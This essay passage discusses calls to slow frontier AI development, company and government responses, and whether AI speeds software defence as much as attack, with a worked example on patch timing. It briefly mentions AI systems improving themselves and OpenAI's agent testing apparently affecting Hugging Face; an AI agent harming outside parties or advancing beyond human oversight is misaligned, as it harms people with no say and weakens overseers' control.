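Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for slower AI development in a 12 September essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve themselves. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators whatever others did. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

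Altman's agreement is notable because he had expected in 2025 that people could adapt to almost anything. The step that both companies promised may let evaluators inside a company notice a problem sooner, but it doesn't slow anything down. Only the other two steps would give everyone more time to act, and both require rivals to agree.

Anthropic's own history shows why that is difficult. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Growiec and Prettner describe this competitive pressure.

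Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. He said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, which implies that each company can decide for itself. That works if the danger falls mainly on the company taking the risk, but Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents. Trump rejected a slowdown more bluntly, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

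Opponents of a slowdown have some reasonable arguments. If careful companies slow down, careless ones could catch up, as Vinge warned about bans. Leading companies also benefit if everyone agrees to roughly preserve the current ranking, so rivals have reason to suspect the motives of Anthropic and OpenAI. A slower pace would also delay the medical and other benefits of AI. As in Gan's model, much depends on how much safety work people complete during a pause, and nobody has yet published a measurement of that for any of the 2026 pauses.

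### Finding and repairing flaws in software

If AI makes defenders faster too, people may be able to keep up without slowing anything down. Software security is a good test of this, because attackers and defenders search the same programs for the same flaws.

AI can do some of the defenders' work. In August 2025, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used programs. The seven finalists together found 54 of these and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. AI systems have become much more capable since, so these results probably understate what the best ones can do now.

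But after a repair is written, the owners of millions of computers still have to install it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a repair for a flaw in Windows. Malicious software called WannaCry used the same flaw 59 days later and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Better detection would not have helped the computers that could use Microsoft's repair.

Suppose that attackers and defenders learn of a software flaw on the same day. AI makes both sides ten times faster at analysing it, but computer owners still install fixes at their old pace.

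| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders write a repair | 10 days | 1 day |
| Owners install it | 50 days | 50 days |
| Attackers prepare an attack | 40 days | 4 days |
| Time when an attack would succeed | 20 days | 47 days |

AI has helped both sides equally, but the owners are exposed for more than twice as long, which is a small example of asymmetric acceleration. However, defenders can search their programs for flaws before anyone else sees them, an advantage the table leaves out. If they found the flaw 47 days before the attackers did, the owners would never be exposed. So who gets to use the best systems first may matter more than how good the systems are. Owners could also let repairs install automatically, as most phones do. If that cut the 50 days to five, the exposure with AI would be two days.

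Installing software changes faster also carries risk. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, and some firms needed days to recover. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) predicts that AI will help banks defend themselves against cyberattacks, but will also make the attacks more sophisticated and force banks to repair their software more often, which could itself cause disruption.

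The Bank is also considering protection that would work even when people can't respond in time. Seers reported that the Bank might require what it calls enhanced recovery, which would let one bank take over another's basic functions during a disruption. Customers could then still pay for groceries even if engineers needed a week to find the cause.
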